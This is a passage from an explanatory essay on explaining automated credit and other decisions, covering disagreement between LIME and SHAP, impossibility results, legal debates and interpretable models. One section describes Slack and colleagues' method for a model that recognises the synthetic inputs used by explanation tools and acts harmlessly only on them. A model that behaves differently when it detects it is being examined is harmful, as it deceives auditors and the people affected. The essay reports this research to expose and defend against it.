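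The researchers then measured the disagreement. They applied six explanation methods to models for four datasets. The methods were LIME, a version of SHAP and four based on the slope of the model's output. One dataset covered 4,937 defendants, with seven factors for each, and another covered 1,000 German loan applicants, with twenty. For a neural network that predicted defendants' risk scores, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods sometimes produced negatively correlated rankings, so factors near the top of one list tended to be near the bottom of the other. The methods generally disagreed more on the German data, perhaps because there were more factors to rank. LIME and SHAP agreed much more in one test on images, where they ranked large blocks of each picture and their rankings had a correlation of 0.90.

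Both methods can be right about the same applicant even when they disagree, because a slope describes what a small change would do, while SHAP compares the applicant with an average. The lender still has to choose which explanation to put in the letter, and Krishna and colleagues found that people choose badly. They showed 25 researchers and data scientists pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. About a third of the reasons people gave concerned the method's theory or how recent it was. Almost as many were that one explanation fitted their intuition better, which means choosing it for being plausible rather than faithful to the model.

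Fourteen of the 25 people had encountered the problem in their own work. Seven used personal rules of thumb, five had no way to resolve it, and two tried to measure faithfulness. The paper's headline figure, that 86 percent either chose arbitrarily or did not know what to do, therefore comes from 12 of these 14 people.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposed training models so that explanation methods agree more about them. That would spare lenders from choosing between conflicting explanations, but two methods can agree and both be misleading.

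The same method can also give different reasons after a lender retrains its model. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of factors can be faithful, stable and complete at once when the factors are strongly correlated. Suppose a lender trains two equally accurate models on the same data, and one relies mostly on card balance and the other on the share of credit limits in use. A faithful ranking has to put a different factor first for each model, so it is not stable. A ranking that stays the same for both must either be wrong about one model or leave the two factors tied, which makes it incomplete. The paper includes a template for disclosing this instability. Without such a warning, an applicant who gets a different reason after retraining might think her finances have changed.

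### What an applicant can conclude from a SHAP value

If Daniel learns that his length of employment lowered his score by 5 points, he will probably assume that staying in his job would raise it. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) that SHAP values alone cannot justify this kind of conclusion if the model could be moderately complex. A simple example shows why. Two lenders award the following points for time in a job, and a third of their applicants fall into each band.

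| Time in present job | Points at Lender A | Points at Lender B |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 1 year | 5 | 5 |
| 1 to 5 years | 10 | 2 |
| More than 5 years | 15 | 23 |
| Average | 10 | 10 |

Daniel has been in his job for six months, so he gets 5 points from either lender. The average is 10 at both, which makes his SHAP value −5 at both. But when he reaches a year, he will gain 5 points at Lender A and lose 3 at Lender B.

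The general proof works in the same way. Whatever a model does near Daniel, it is possible to change what it does far away from him until his SHAP value is any number at all. Bilodeau and colleagues express the result as

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Suppose somebody uses a rule for reading SHAP values to judge whether more of a factor would raise a model's score. The rule's sensitivity is its worst success rate on models where more would raise the score, and its specificity is its worst success rate on models where it would not. If the rule is right at least 80 percent of the time on every model where more would raise the score, it can be right only 20 percent of the time on a model where more would lower it. Tossing a coin is just as good when the two rates are added together, since it is right 50 percent of the time on both kinds of model.

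The theorem covers SHAP and any other method with two properties. The first is that the factors' shares add up to the difference from the average. The second is that each share depends only on its own factor when the model adds up separate points for each factor. The theorem also assumes that the factor can vary around the person's value, that some of the comparison group fall outside that range, and that the model comes from a family flexible enough to change direction, as ordinary neural networks can. It does not apply if the reader knows the model is a straight-line formula, because SHAP then gives the right direction.

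Because the theorem concerns the worst case, real models might behave better. To find out, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets, including one on credit approval, and examined 20 cases from each dataset. They raised and lowered factors by up to 10 percent of their range, ran the model and checked whether SHAP had indicated the better direction. SHAP did about as well as guessing in almost every experiment. LIME and plain slopes did much better on some of the non-image data, but they often failed too. Nobody could have known in advance which method would work.

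These results show that Daniel cannot safely plan around his SHAP value, but they do not show that SHAP values are false, because he did get 5 points fewer than average. The lender can answer his question directly by running its model on his file with his time in the job changed to twelve months. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend this approach and calculate how many runs it would take to answer a harder question, whether a model responds to small changes in any of ten factors. If the model's output cannot change too abruptly, about 20,000 runs would detect a response more than 90 percent of the time, with no false alarms.

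### When an explanation reveals nothing about other cases

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, extended the question to counterfactuals and other methods. They asked whether someone who receives an explanation of one decision can learn anything from it about what the model would do with different facts. Their test takes every model of a certain kind that would give Daniel 78 points and discards those that would have produced a different explanation for him. The explanation is uninformative if, for every list of other applicants, the remaining models can still produce every combination of scores that was possible before the others were discarded.

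Several of their results concern decision trees, which sort people using a series of yes-or-no questions about each person's factors. A tree's depth is the largest number of questions it uses for any one person.

| Explanation | Informative if the model may be arbitrarily complex? | What would make it informative |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP values | No | A known limit on the depth of the tree |
| The slope of the score at the applicant's values | No | Known limits on how steep the slope is and how fast it changes |
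| A rule with exceptions, such as "we refuse 95 percent of people with less than a year in their job" | No | A known limit on depth, or a rule with no exceptions |
| A change that would have worked | No | A known limit on depth |
| The smallest change that would have worked | Yes | Nothing more |

SHAP values can be uninformative even when the model only adds up points for each factor, as a scorecard does. If the lender can make the bands as narrow as it likes, we can't infer anything about Daniel's points at seven months from his points at six. The smallest successful change does tell us about other cases, because every smaller change would have failed. But practical software searches for a nearby change without guaranteeing that it has found the nearest, so a smaller change might also have succeeded. Collecting explanations for any finite number of additional applicants doesn't solve the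 problem either.

The theorem is less damaging than it may sound, because no lender uses an infinitely complex model. A lender that limits its trees to three questions meets the condition for SHAP, but only if it tells the applicant about the limit, which an ordinary refusal letter does not do. The theorem also covers only what the recipient can rule out with certainty. Günther and colleagues leave open whether many explanations together could show that some kinds of behaviour are very unlikely. They still regard explanations as useful for exploring data and finding bugs, where an occasional wrong conclusion may do little harm. But their standard is low. An explanation counts as informative if it rules out anything at all about other cases, even if that doesn't help Daniel decide what to do next.

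### When the lender chooses the reasons

Even honest lenders face these limits, and a lender may also have an interest in what its reasons reveal. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes situations where everyone shares a goal, such as engineers fixing a model, from those where the parties' interests conflict. A bank has little incentive to give a customer the most revealing reasons if it expects her to use them against it.

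Whoever explains a decision also has plenty of room to choose other reasons. Bordt and colleagues list four choices that affect the explanation: the method, its settings, the group of people used for comparison and the exact shape of the model. They ran four methods on one prediction about one person, using a model with 12 factors. SHAP attributed a large share of the prediction to the first factor, whereas a method based on counterfactuals ranked the ninth factor highest. The researchers argue that a complex model generally contains no single true reason that could show which method is right.

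Daniel's lender could do this even with its four-row scorecard, by picking the comparison that puts payment history ahead of employment. It would not have to falsify anything, and Daniel could not tell from the letter. The argument doesn't show how common this is. A lender with nothing to hide may just use its software's default settings.

A lender could also deceive people deliberately. Slack and colleagues showed how to build a biased model whose explanations look harmless. The made-up variations that LIME and SHAP use to test a model are often odd, such as a 22-year-old with 30 years in the same job. Slack and colleagues trained a second model to recognise these made-up people. The combined system applied a biased rule to real people and a harmless one to made-up people, so the explanations mostly reflected the harmless rule.

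They tried this on data about 6,172 Florida defendants, 1,994 American communities and 1,000 German loan applicants. The biased rules used only race for the defendants and communities, and only sex for the loan applicants. Against LIME, a harmless factor ranked first in every test case for the defendants and communities, and in 91 percent for the loan applicants. Against SHAP, the figures were 84 percent for defendants, 100 percent for communities and 85 percent for loan applicants. When the harmless rule used two factors instead of one, the disguise kept race out of first place against SHAP in only 67 percent of cases for defendants and 71 percent for communities.

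On real cases, the systems built to fool LIME always gave the same answer as the openly biased rule, but fooling SHAP changed some decisions, so those systems matched the rule only 75 to 91 percent of the time. Anyone who looked at the decisions would have caught most of this bias, whatever explanation LIME produced, because it is easy to see when a model labels nearly every Black defendant high-risk and nearly everyone else low-risk. A lender with a subtler bias would be harder to catch this way.

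Later work includes *SHLIME* (2025), an attempt to foil the attack, and research cited by Günther and colleagues on developing a model and its harmless explanations together. A company that nobody checks would not need such techniques to mislead people. Dun & Bradstreet apparently just showed CK a different score from the one that had lost her the phone contract.

### Fixed methods, outside tests and explanation cards

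A regulator could reduce the lender's freedom by prescribing one method, one set of settings and one comparison group. Regulation B's commentary does this in part by naming two acceptable comparisons. A fixed method would stop a lender from picking whichever reasons suited it for each applicant, but the lender could still design its model to look good under that method. In Slack and colleagues' tests, changing LIME's settings did not expose a model designed to fool LIME, but switching to SHAP did. A regulator might therefore prescribe one method for lenders' letters and let its examiners use others without warning.

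Examiners would need access to the model and to real applicants' files. Bordt and colleagues doubt that testing explanations is a good use of that access. They argue that a tester can at best show that an explanation is consistent with the decision, and that anyone able to do more than this would usually learn more by testing the decisions directly. Their argument is convincing for discrimination, as the crude bias in Slack and colleagues' models illustrates, but less so for a single refusal like Daniel's. He wants to know whether the reason in his letter is true, and an examiner who reran the model on his file could at least tell him whether twelve months in the job would have been enough.

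The explanation cards that Günther and colleagues proposed in 2026 would make the lender do some of this testing before it sends the letter. In one of their examples, a model predicts a low income for someone who has a bachelor's degree and works 25 hours a week. The counterfactual is a master's degree and 32 hours a week. According to the card, this works only if the person's education does not go beyond a master's degree. Someone who saw only the counterfactual might reasonably have thought a doctorate would be even better.

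In another example, a doctor uses a model that predicts heart disease. For one patient, a plot of SHAP values for similar people rose with age, which suggested that the model would predict a higher risk if the patient were older. But when the researchers changed only the patient's age and ran the model, the predicted risk fell. This can happen because changing one factor may also change the SHAP values of others, such as whether exercise brings on chest pain. To deal with this, the card adds lines around the plot that mark the largest and smallest changes in the prediction when the ages of the 50 most similar patients are varied. If the lines are far apart, the doctor can see that the plot doesn't show what the model would do.

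Günther and colleagues also prove that a counterfactual becomes informative, in the sense of their earlier theorem, once the card gives a range around it within which the answer stays the same. The range may be too small to be useful, but the applicant would then know that. They have not yet tested whether people understand the cards. Their loan and income cards describe single decision trees, where software can read the range directly from the tree's questions. People can often follow a small tree without any post hoc method, and finding a reliable range for a model made of hundreds of trees would be harder.

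The lender would still fill in the card and could make false statements there too. But an examiner could test those statements more easily than a SHAP value. For example, the card would be wrong if the model still refused the same applicant with the recommended savings and no checking account.

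## Why can a true reason still make no sense to people?

Suppose an examiner reruns Ruth's application and confirms that the address reason in her letter is true. She would have got the loan if she had moved into her home last month. The rule is short enough to memorize, but she still has no idea why a bank would prefer to lend to people who have just moved.

Selbst and Barocas argued in 2018 that disclosing a rule, or explaining it clearly, at most removes its inscrutability, because people who understand a rule may still be unable to judge whether it is justified. To judge that, they fall back on intuition and ask whether the factor seems to have anything to do with the outcome. Social scientists make a similar check on their own measures, which they call face validity.

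According to Selbst and Barocas, people who call for explanations usually rely on this step without acknowledging it. The legal scholar Pauline Kim, for example, wrote that when people can interpret a model, they can at least discuss whether the factors behind its results are acceptable. Selbst and Barocas ask what people would say in such a discussion. If the factor is missed payments, somebody will point out that people who have missed payments before tend to miss them again, and that will probably settle it. Nobody would have much to say about a factor like two years at an address.

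Organisations value machine learning partly because it finds patterns that people miss. A loan officer could write down an obvious pattern without any software. Intuition is therefore least useful for judging the rules that make the technology worth having.

### Rules that people can reject

In the mid-1990s, researchers trained several kinds of model to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest at home. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes one model, made of readable rules, that gave patients with asthma a lower risk than other patients. The pattern was real, because doctors usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than patients in general. A hospital that followed the rule might have sent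 these patients home without the intensive care that had lowered their death rate.

The researchers noticed the problem because they could read the rules. They also had neural networks, which predicted deaths more accurately and had presumably learned the same pattern. They could have corrected the networks for asthma, but they could not tell what else might need correcting. If pregnant women with pneumonia also got aggressive treatment, for example, a network might rate them as safe to send home. They chose a less accurate logistic regression, whose weight on asthma they could change by hand.

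Intuition worked here because doctors knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, a fact that was not in the data. They were less sure why the patients with asthma had done so well. Caruana and colleagues state the intensive care explanation as fact, but according to the summary of a conference talk, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the doctors only thought it probable. They also thought that people with asthma probably notice breathing trouble sooner and get to hospital faster.

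Some outside evidence supports the treatment part of this account. IHPI's *Who needs to be in an ICU?*, a summary from a health policy institute at the University of Michigan, reports that among pneumonia patients with no obvious need for intensive care, those who received it were 6 percent more likely to survive than similar patients on a general ward. The finding is not specific to patients with asthma. The doctors could reject the rule without the full explanation, as long as they knew that asthma does not protect people from pneumonia.

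Selbst and Barocas's next example is a model that classified photographs as wolves or huskies. Ribeiro and colleagues used their explanation method, LIME, to show that the model relied on snow in the background rather than on the animals. They had made the model bad on purpose by training it on 20 pictures, chosen so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. Selbst and Barocas nevertheless describe the reliance on snow as a discovery.

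They then showed ten of the model's predictions, two of them wrong, to 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning. At first, 10 students trusted the model and 12 mentioned snow or the background as something it might be using. After seeing the explanations, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. The study did not include a good model for comparison, so we cannot tell whether the students would also have lost trust in a sound rule that looked odd.

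Anyone can see that snow is not part of a wolf, and the mistake is easy to explain because wolves often live in snowy places. But this explanation is weaker than it seems. Huskies pull sledges, so a story about snowy huskies would have sounded just as good. Selbst and Barocas admit in a footnote that while writing, they disagreed about which animal had the snow until they looked it up.

### Patterns that are merely strange

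Selbst and Barocas then imagine that the hospital's model had relied on skin cancer instead of asthma. They argue that it would be wrong to dismiss this as an accident of the data, but that even an expert could not find a sensible explanation for it. This may underrate experts. If skin cancer seemed to lower the risk, a doctor could say that these patients have regular check-ups, which catch pneumonia early, much like the explanation for asthma. That might be true, but the doctor would have thought of it only because the model had produced the pattern.

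Caruana and colleagues found real patterns of this kind when they trained a newer, readable model on the records of 14,199 pneumonia patients from the earlier project. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also seemed to lower the risk of death. The researchers again suspected that early and aggressive treatment was the reason, but wanted further investigation before removing either factor.

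The risk also jumped at ages 67 and 86. The researchers suggested that the first jump might reflect retirement, which might affect how active people are, what insurance they have and how soon they see a doctor. They found the second harder to explain. Doctors might treat patients over 85 differently, or the jump might be a quirk of the model. They suggested training the model on other samples to see whether the jump was still there, a check that works even if nobody can explain the jump.

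Kim gives an example from employment. A study found that employees who had installed a web browser that did not come with their computer stayed longer in their jobs. Kim thought that the link might reflect some unobserved quality or be a complete coincidence. An executive at the company involved suggested that installing a browser shows that somebody is an informed consumer who makes active choices. If the study had found that these employees left sooner, he could have explained that too, by saying that people who are dissatisfied with the standard browser are also more easily dissatisfied with their jobs.

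Ruth's address row is strange in a different way. Most people can accept that time at an address might matter, but they cannot make sense of the shape of the rule. People find it easy to extrapolate when more of something always helps or always hurts, which mathematicians call monotonicity. In the row that Taylor described, the points drop from 39 to 30 and then 27, and take seven and a half years to get back to 39, so neither "stay put" nor "move often" summarizes it well.

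People disagree about whether to allow such rules by default, and neither default helps anyone tell a good strange rule from a bad one. The researchers in the asthma and snow examples looked for obvious mistakes, which leaves strange rules in place. Kim would make them illegal if they also disadvantage a protected group. The legal scholars James Grimmelmann and Daniel Westreich take a similar view. They imagine an employer whose model uses musical taste, which is linked both to job performance and to membership of a protected group. If the employer cannot explain why taste should matter, Grimmelmann and Westreich would presume that the model is using it as a stand-in for the group. Selbst and Barocas reply that taste might reflect some other quality that nobody has measured.

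### Would causes make more sense than correlations?

Selbst and Barocas think people mind correlations that do not fit a familiar story about causes, and that story may be wrong. Few people mind when a bank counts missed payments, even though an old missed payment may not cause the next one. If Ruth objected that the bank had found a mere correlation, and that it should count only things that cause people to repay or default, Selbst and Barocas would think she had misidentified her complaint.

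A cause can also make as little sense to people as a correlation. Selbst and Barocas point out that people's behavior may depend on mood, sleep, food and much else besides rational choice. Suppose a lender sends payment reminders at random times of day and finds that evening reminders reduce missed payments among customers with two credit cards but increase them among customers with three. Because the lender chose the times at random, it has good evidence that the reminders caused the difference, but a customer with three cards would be as baffled as Ruth.

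A hospital that allowed only causal factors in its model might still have kept the asthma rule. If the doctors were right, asthma did cause the lower death rate, because it got patients into intensive care. The hospital could then have sent the wrong patients home. It needed to estimate how likely patients with asthma were to die without intensive care.

Selbst and Barocas say that the only advantage of causal models in such cases would be more reliable predictions. That seems too pessimistic from Ruth's point of view. A bank that knew what makes people repay could tell her which changes would make her a safer borrower, though she might still find the advice odd. Her present bank can only tell her which changes would raise her score.

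### What people expect from an explanation

Research on how people explain things to each other helps identify what Ruth's letter lacks. The computer scientist Tim Miller reviewed studies from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science. Mittelstadt and colleagues used his review to argue that everyday explanations are contrastive, selective and social.

"Contrastive" means that people ask why one thing happened instead of another. They are more likely to ask when an event seems abnormal, for instance because it breaks a social norm. Ruth wants to know why the bank refused her when she expected a loan. "If you had moved in last month, we would have lent to you" is a contrastive answer, but it is more surprising than the refusal. She will now want to know why newcomers are better risks than otherwise similar people who have lived somewhere for two years. That is a question about borrowers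 in general, and the bank cannot answer it by analysing its scorecard.

People also select which causes to mention when they explain something. They rarely expect a complete list, and they choose one or two causes that suit what the listener already believes and wants to know. Explanation software usually selects factors by how much they affected the score. Ruth needs little help to understand why a bank considers her card balances, so a person explaining the decision to her would spend most of the time on the address.

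If a loan officer told Ruth, "You have lived there for two years," she could ask, "So what?" and the officer would also have to respond. Mittelstadt and colleagues report that explanations in conversation resemble arguments, in which people back up their claims about causes and defend their relevance. A letter gives Ruth the claim but doesn't back it up or explain why it is relevant.

An organisation can also take advantage of what people expect. Mittelstadt and colleagues warn that an explainer may want to build trust while the listener wants to understand an odd cause. The explainer can then discourage questions, they warn, by offering a reason that sounds acceptable. For example, a company might cite "leadership" when it stands in for a legally protected characteristic. Ruth's bank would get fewer complaints if it cited only card balances, though American law forbids leaving out a principal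 reason.

### Why should credit history predict car insurance claims?

American car insurers have used credit scores to set prices since the early 1990s. Regulators have argued about this for decades, and many of them found it strange. The sociologist Barbara Kiviat (2019) studied the debate in *The Moral Limits of Predictive Practices*, using more than 6,600 pages of documents and 28 hours of recordings.

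The usual principle in car insurance is that a price is fair if it reflects what the insurer expects the customer to cost. On that principle, the regulators could have stopped once statistical studies had convinced most of them that people with lower scores cost more, but they went on to ask why. Insurers protested that nobody had ever asked them to explain a correlation before. At a hearing in Florida in 2009, an actuary said that the reason for the correlation was "not a knowable thing" for any factor.

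Insurers still offered the explanation that irresponsible people both pay their debts late and drive carelessly. Some regulators thought instead that low income leads both to low credit scores and to more claims. Credit scores predict claims, which are not the same as accidents, and a driver with little money is more likely to claim for a dent that a richer driver would pay to fix. Both explanations fit the correlation equally well. But while policymakers were generally willing to let people pay more for being irresponsible, many were not willing to let them pay more for being poor.

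They also asked why people had low scores, and talked about illness, divorce and lost jobs. Georgia's insurance commissioner wanted to know how a missing figure for a customer's debt could count against the customer. A state representative in Michigan said it was absurd that people like his grandparents, who paid cash for everything, should pay higher rates. Many states later made exceptions for events such as serious illness.

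Kiviat found that most of these policymakers wanted a plausible theory of the cause rather than statistical proof. They used the theory to decide who was to blame. That is reasonable to want to know, but a price could look fair because of a false story about carelessness, or unfair because of one about poverty. Someone could have tested part of the disagreement by checking whether credit scores predict accidents in police records as well as they predict claims.

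By contrast, regulators barely questioned devices that record how hard people brake and turn. Nearly everyone accepts that people who have driven dangerously are likely to do so again and should pay more as a result.

### Which factors do people think are fair?

Members of the public reason in much the same way. For *Which Data Fairly Differentiate?* (2021), Kiviat surveyed 1,095 American adults in February 2019. Each rated the fairness of 16 factors a car insurer might use and 16 a lender might use. She told them that, according to the companies, statistical analysis had shown that every factor helped predict claims or unpaid loans.

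This did not persuade people to accept them all. Three-quarters thought it fair for car insurers to use speeding tickets, but only a third thought it fair for lenders to do so. Sixty-eight percent approved of lenders using credit reports and scores, and 36 percent approved of car insurers using them. The factor closest to Ruth's address row was the number of addresses a person had had in the past five years. Thirty-six percent said lenders could fairly use it, and 37 percent said they could not.

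When people explained why a factor was fair, some cited the statistics, but far more described a connection that made sense to them. One wrote that a person's past addresses show "if you are stable or not". Those who objected often said the factor grouped people who deserved different treatment, since people move because they are evicted but also for a better job or to be near family. One person objected to insurers tracking when people drive: "A person might have to work 3rd shift or be a drug dealer."

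These answers measure what people find fair, but they are weak evidence of which rules are sound. People also judged each factor by its name, without seeing how a company would score it. Someone who thinks frequent movers are unstable might approve of "length of residence" on Ruth's scorecard without knowing that it favours newcomers.

Kiviat also points out that companies have an incentive to promote the stories that make their data acceptable. When the statistics alone did not convince policymakers in the insurance debate, the industry kept repeating that credit scores were a sign of personal responsibility.

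### When is a sensible story good evidence?

A made-up story with no evidence behind it may make Ruth's address row seem less strange. Landlords and mortgage lenders check people's finances before they move in, so an applicant who moved last month has just passed a check. Ruth passed hers two years ago, and a lot could have gone wrong since. People who have stayed for seven and a half years have shown that they can keep up with the rent.

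Selbst and Barocas warn that people cannot resist explaining a surprising pattern, and that the explanation may feel coherent without being reliable. Psychologists call this the narrative fallacy. Intuition can also make people reject a good rule because it is unfamiliar. Selbst and Barocas quote the psychologist Daniel Kahneman on studies in which people made worse predictions than a formula even when they had the formula's score. These people thought they could overrule the formula because they knew something extra about the case, but they were wrong more often than not.

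One test of a story is whether an equally good story would fit the opposite pattern; if one would, the story fails. The browser story and the story about wolves in snowy places both fail. The doctors' objection to the asthma rule passes, because they would not have objected to a rule that asthma raises the risk.

A story is also more useful if it predicts something nobody has looked at yet. If recent financial checks explain the address row, newcomers who moved in with their parents should not do unusually well, because nobody checked their finances. The bank could look this up in its records. Selbst and Barocas count the ability to produce competing explanations among the strengths of intuition, and that ability is most valuable when somebody tests the explanations.

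Ribeiro and colleagues ran an experiment in which people's intuition improved a model that sorted online postings about Christianity from postings about atheism. The model correctly sorted 94 percent of postings it had not seen before, but only 57 percent of pages from a new set of websites, because it relied on clues such as authors' names. The researchers recruited people online who were not experts in machine learning, showed them the words behind some of the model's decisions and asked which words it should ignore. Over three rounds, the model became more accurate on the websites, which none of these people had seen. The people also largely agreed on which words to remove. Of the roughly 200 words removed on average, 174 were picked by at least half of them.

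They succeeded because they knew what the words meant, and the researchers could check the result on fresh data. Ruth is in a much worse position, and so is her bank's most experienced loan officer. The officer may well have noticed that people who miss payments tend to miss more. But nobody has personally watched enough borrowers to sense that, among people with the same income, job and debts, two years at an address is worth 12 points less than two months.

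Intuition is therefore probably a better guide to whether a factor matters than to how much it matters or in what pattern. The pneumonia data give a rough idea of how much knowing the size and pattern of effects improves predictions. In the 1990s, medical experts had divided ages and other measurements into bands that made clinical sense. When Caruana and colleagues used those bands in their newer model instead of the exact figures, its accuracy fell by about 0.01, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfection scores 1. The loss was small, but the model's whole lead over logistic regression was only about 0.014.

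This complicates Selbst and Barocas's claim about where the value of machine learning lies. Some of that value may come from factors that nobody would have thought of, such as a person's web browser, but on these data most of the gain came from fitting better curves to factors that any doctor would accept. An applicant who is told only the name of such a factor may find the reason sensible and never learn that the model's curve for it is odd.

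## Should models be limited to factors whose relevance people can see?

Even if Ruth's address row predicts repayment, lawmakers have to decide whether her bank may use it. They could forbid factors that nobody can connect with repayment. They could let the bank choose its factors but require a model simple enough for people to read and correct. Or they could allow strange rules as long as the bank keeps a record of how it built the model and why.

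### Restricting the factors

American employment law contains a version of the first approach. Since the Supreme Court decided *Griggs v. Duke Power* in 1971, an employer whose hiring test screens out one racial group more than others has had to show that the test has a "manifest relationship" to the job. Selbst and Barocas point out that this requirement could apply to the whole model or to each factor in it. If it applies to the whole model, a model that accurately predicts how much applicants will sell meets it for a sales job, even if one factor is their choice of web browser. If it applies to each factor, the employer has to show that browser choice is related to the job.

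Pauline Kim argues that accuracy is too easy a test. Software that searches for correlations will always find some, so any competently built model would pass. When a model disadvantages a protected group, she would make the employer prove that flaws in the data are not distorting the results and that the correlations the model relies on are meaningful as well as statistically valid. An employer that could not interpret its model would fail this stricter test.

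Grimmelmann and Westreich (2017), in *Incomprehensible Discrimination*, argue for a similar rule through a fictional court judgment. The police department in a city of animals builds a hiring model from its personnel files, using factors that include each officer's favourite pop song. The software is not given anyone's species, but the department then hires almost no herbivores. The judgment uses four officers to show what may have gone wrong.

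| Officer | Diet | Model's score | Actual performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amy | Herbivore | 100 | 50 |
| Charles | Herbivore | 100 | 150 |
| Bert | Carnivore | 150 | 100 |
| Denise | Carnivore | 150 | 200 |

The scores predict performance, since the two officers who scored 150 average 150 on performance and the two who scored 100 average 100. But the officers' diets would have predicted it equally well. The court therefore orders the department to show that the model is more than a stand-in for species, preferably by explaining why its factors matter. The department could justify using the song if it had evidence that officers who listen to fast music exercise more and so catch more criminals. This duty applies only when software derived the model and the results disadvantage a protected group, so an employer whose hiring was balanced could keep using songs without explaining why they matter.

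Grimmelmann and Westreich put the burden on the employer because it controls the data and the model, and can either use fewer obscure factors or explain more of them. But the department could also detect a stand-in for group membership without explaining why music matters, by checking whether its model ranks herbivores correctly among themselves. The model fails this check because it gives Amy and Charles the same score, although he performs three times as well. A model that ranked people correctly within each group would have to be measuring something besides group membership, even if nobody knew what.

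This kind of rule helps applicants from protected groups when an unexplained factor really is a stand-in for group membership, but it can also hurt them. Selbst and Barocas imagine a lender that uses social media data with no obvious link to repayment. The model disadvantages Black applicants, but the lender has found that it would disadvantage them more without the data. If the law required an intuitive link, the lender would have to drop the data, leaving Black applicants worse off. The rule would also favour lenders whose engineers are good at inventing explanations. An engineer could testify that people tend to have friends like themselves, so friends with poor credit are a warning sign, without knowing whether this is why the model works.

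### What American bank regulators now advise

In December 2016 Lael Brainard, a governor of the Federal Reserve, similarly warned lenders that some new kinds of data might have no "broadly agreed upon or empirically established nexus with creditworthiness", according to Finextra's *Fed Governor sounds warning on alternative credit scoring data* (2016). Her wording suggests that good statistics might be enough to establish a nexus, or link, even without broad agreement.

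Evans (2017), a lawyer at the Federal Reserve, advised lenders in *Keeping Fintech Fair* to ask first about the link between a factor and repayment. The more speculative the link, Evans warned, the greater the risk of breaking the laws against discrimination in lending. Detailed records from an applicant's bank account have an obvious link to repayment. The school she attended and the credit histories of her online friends have a weaker one, and may reflect race. Selbst and Barocas attribute Evans's advice to the Federal Reserve Board, but the article appeared in Consumer Compliance Outlook, which carries a notice that its contents do not necessarily reflect the Board's views.

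Evans recommended carefully analyzing factors whose relevance people can't see, rather than banning them. This was reasonable, because a lender restricted to familiar factors has little information about applicants without credit scores. About 26 million Americans had no credit record, and another 19.4 million had too little recent data for a score.

The advice has since lost much of its legal force. Speculative factors were a legal risk for lenders mainly because they might have a disparate impact, and the CFPB removed disparate impact from Regulation B in July 2026. The change follows an April 2025 executive order that, according to NCLC, directs agencies to eliminate disparate impact from their guidance, regulations and enforcement. Federal agencies can also stop bringing disparate-impact cases against employers, but rejected applicants can still sue because Congress wrote disparate impact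 into the employment statute in 1991.

Regulators have also replaced their guidance on model risk, the danger that a bank will lose money or make bad decisions by relying on a model. The 2011 version advised banks to use expert judgement "to check the intuition behind the outcomes". The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which it issued with two other regulators on 17 April, refers instead to whether results are reasonable and appropriate. The new guidance is meant mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and regulators will not criticise a bank just for departing from it.

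On the same day, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) withdrew its 1997 guidance on credit scoring, which dealt more directly with factors whose relevance is hard to see. Under that guidance, a factor needed no further scrutiny if it was statistically related to loan performance and had "an understandable relationship" to the applicant's creditworthiness. This was the clearest official statement that a credit factor should make sense to people, and Grimmelmann and Westreich had relied on it as a precedent. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) presents the withdrawal as part of a general update and does not criticise the test.

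### Restricting the model's form

Ruth's bank could satisfy a law that required readable models without changing anything. Its scorecard is a simple additive model, which has the form

score = a + f₁(income) + f₂(time in job) + f₃(time at address) + …

where a is a starting value and each f turns one factor into points. A scorecard does this in steps, while newer additive models use curves that software fits to the data, sometimes with extra terms for pairs of factors. The readable pneumonia model that Caruana and colleagues built was of this kind. Anyone can plot the curves, notice a strange dip and flatten it by hand. The lender doesn't need a post hoc method, because the points for each factor are the calculation itself. Other software searches for the best short scorecard, with perhaps five factors and small whole numbers, so that a person can add up the score in her head.

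A lender can also impose a monotonic constraint, which fixes the direction in which a factor may affect the score. For example, a bank could use one to ensure that more missed payments never raise a score.

| Missed payments in past two years | Past customers | Points from the data alone | Points with the constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,000 | 60 | 60 |
| One | 600 | 40 | 40 |
| Two | 300 | 25 | 26.25 |
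| Three or more | 100 | 30 | 26.25 |

If the scores followed the data alone, somebody with two missed payments could gain five points by missing a third. The bank may have lent to people with three or more only when a loan officer knew something reassuring about them, so the few such customers in its records did unusually well. The constraint rules out this increase. The closest fit that satisfies it gives the last two groups the same score, their average weighted by the number of customers: (300 × 25 + 100 × 30) / 400 = 26.25.

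Lenders can apply the same constraint to a model made of hundreds of decision trees. The model stays inscrutable, but the lender can truthfully promise applicants that, with everything else unchanged, fewer missed payments will never lower their score. This removes one danger of counterfactual advice, which is that a person who does more than the letter suggests will get a worse result.

Somebody still has to choose the direction, probably by intuition. Suppose Ruth's bank decides that points must never fall as people stay longer at an address, and ends up giving 32 points to everyone who has been there less than seven and a half years. If nothing else changes, Ruth scores 187 and still misses the cut-off of 190. An applicant with the same answers who moved in last month drops from 194 to 187 and no longer gets the loan. Nobody can now improve a score by moving house, which is a gain. But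 if the original pattern was sound, the bank is refusing a good customer because the accurate rule looked odd.

### How much accuracy do readable models lose?

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin made the best-known case for interpretable models in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019). She argues that an explanation simpler than the model must be wrong about it somewhere, because if the two always agreed, a lender could use the explanation in place of the model. If an explanation matches the model in 90 percent of cases, the person reading it cannot tell whether hers is among the 10 percent it gets wrong.

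Rudin also argues that lenders and courts need not give up accuracy to avoid this problem. When the data consist of meaningful factors, such as debts or past convictions, many different models usually predict about equally well, so at least one of them is likely to be simple. Finding it may take more computing and expert time.

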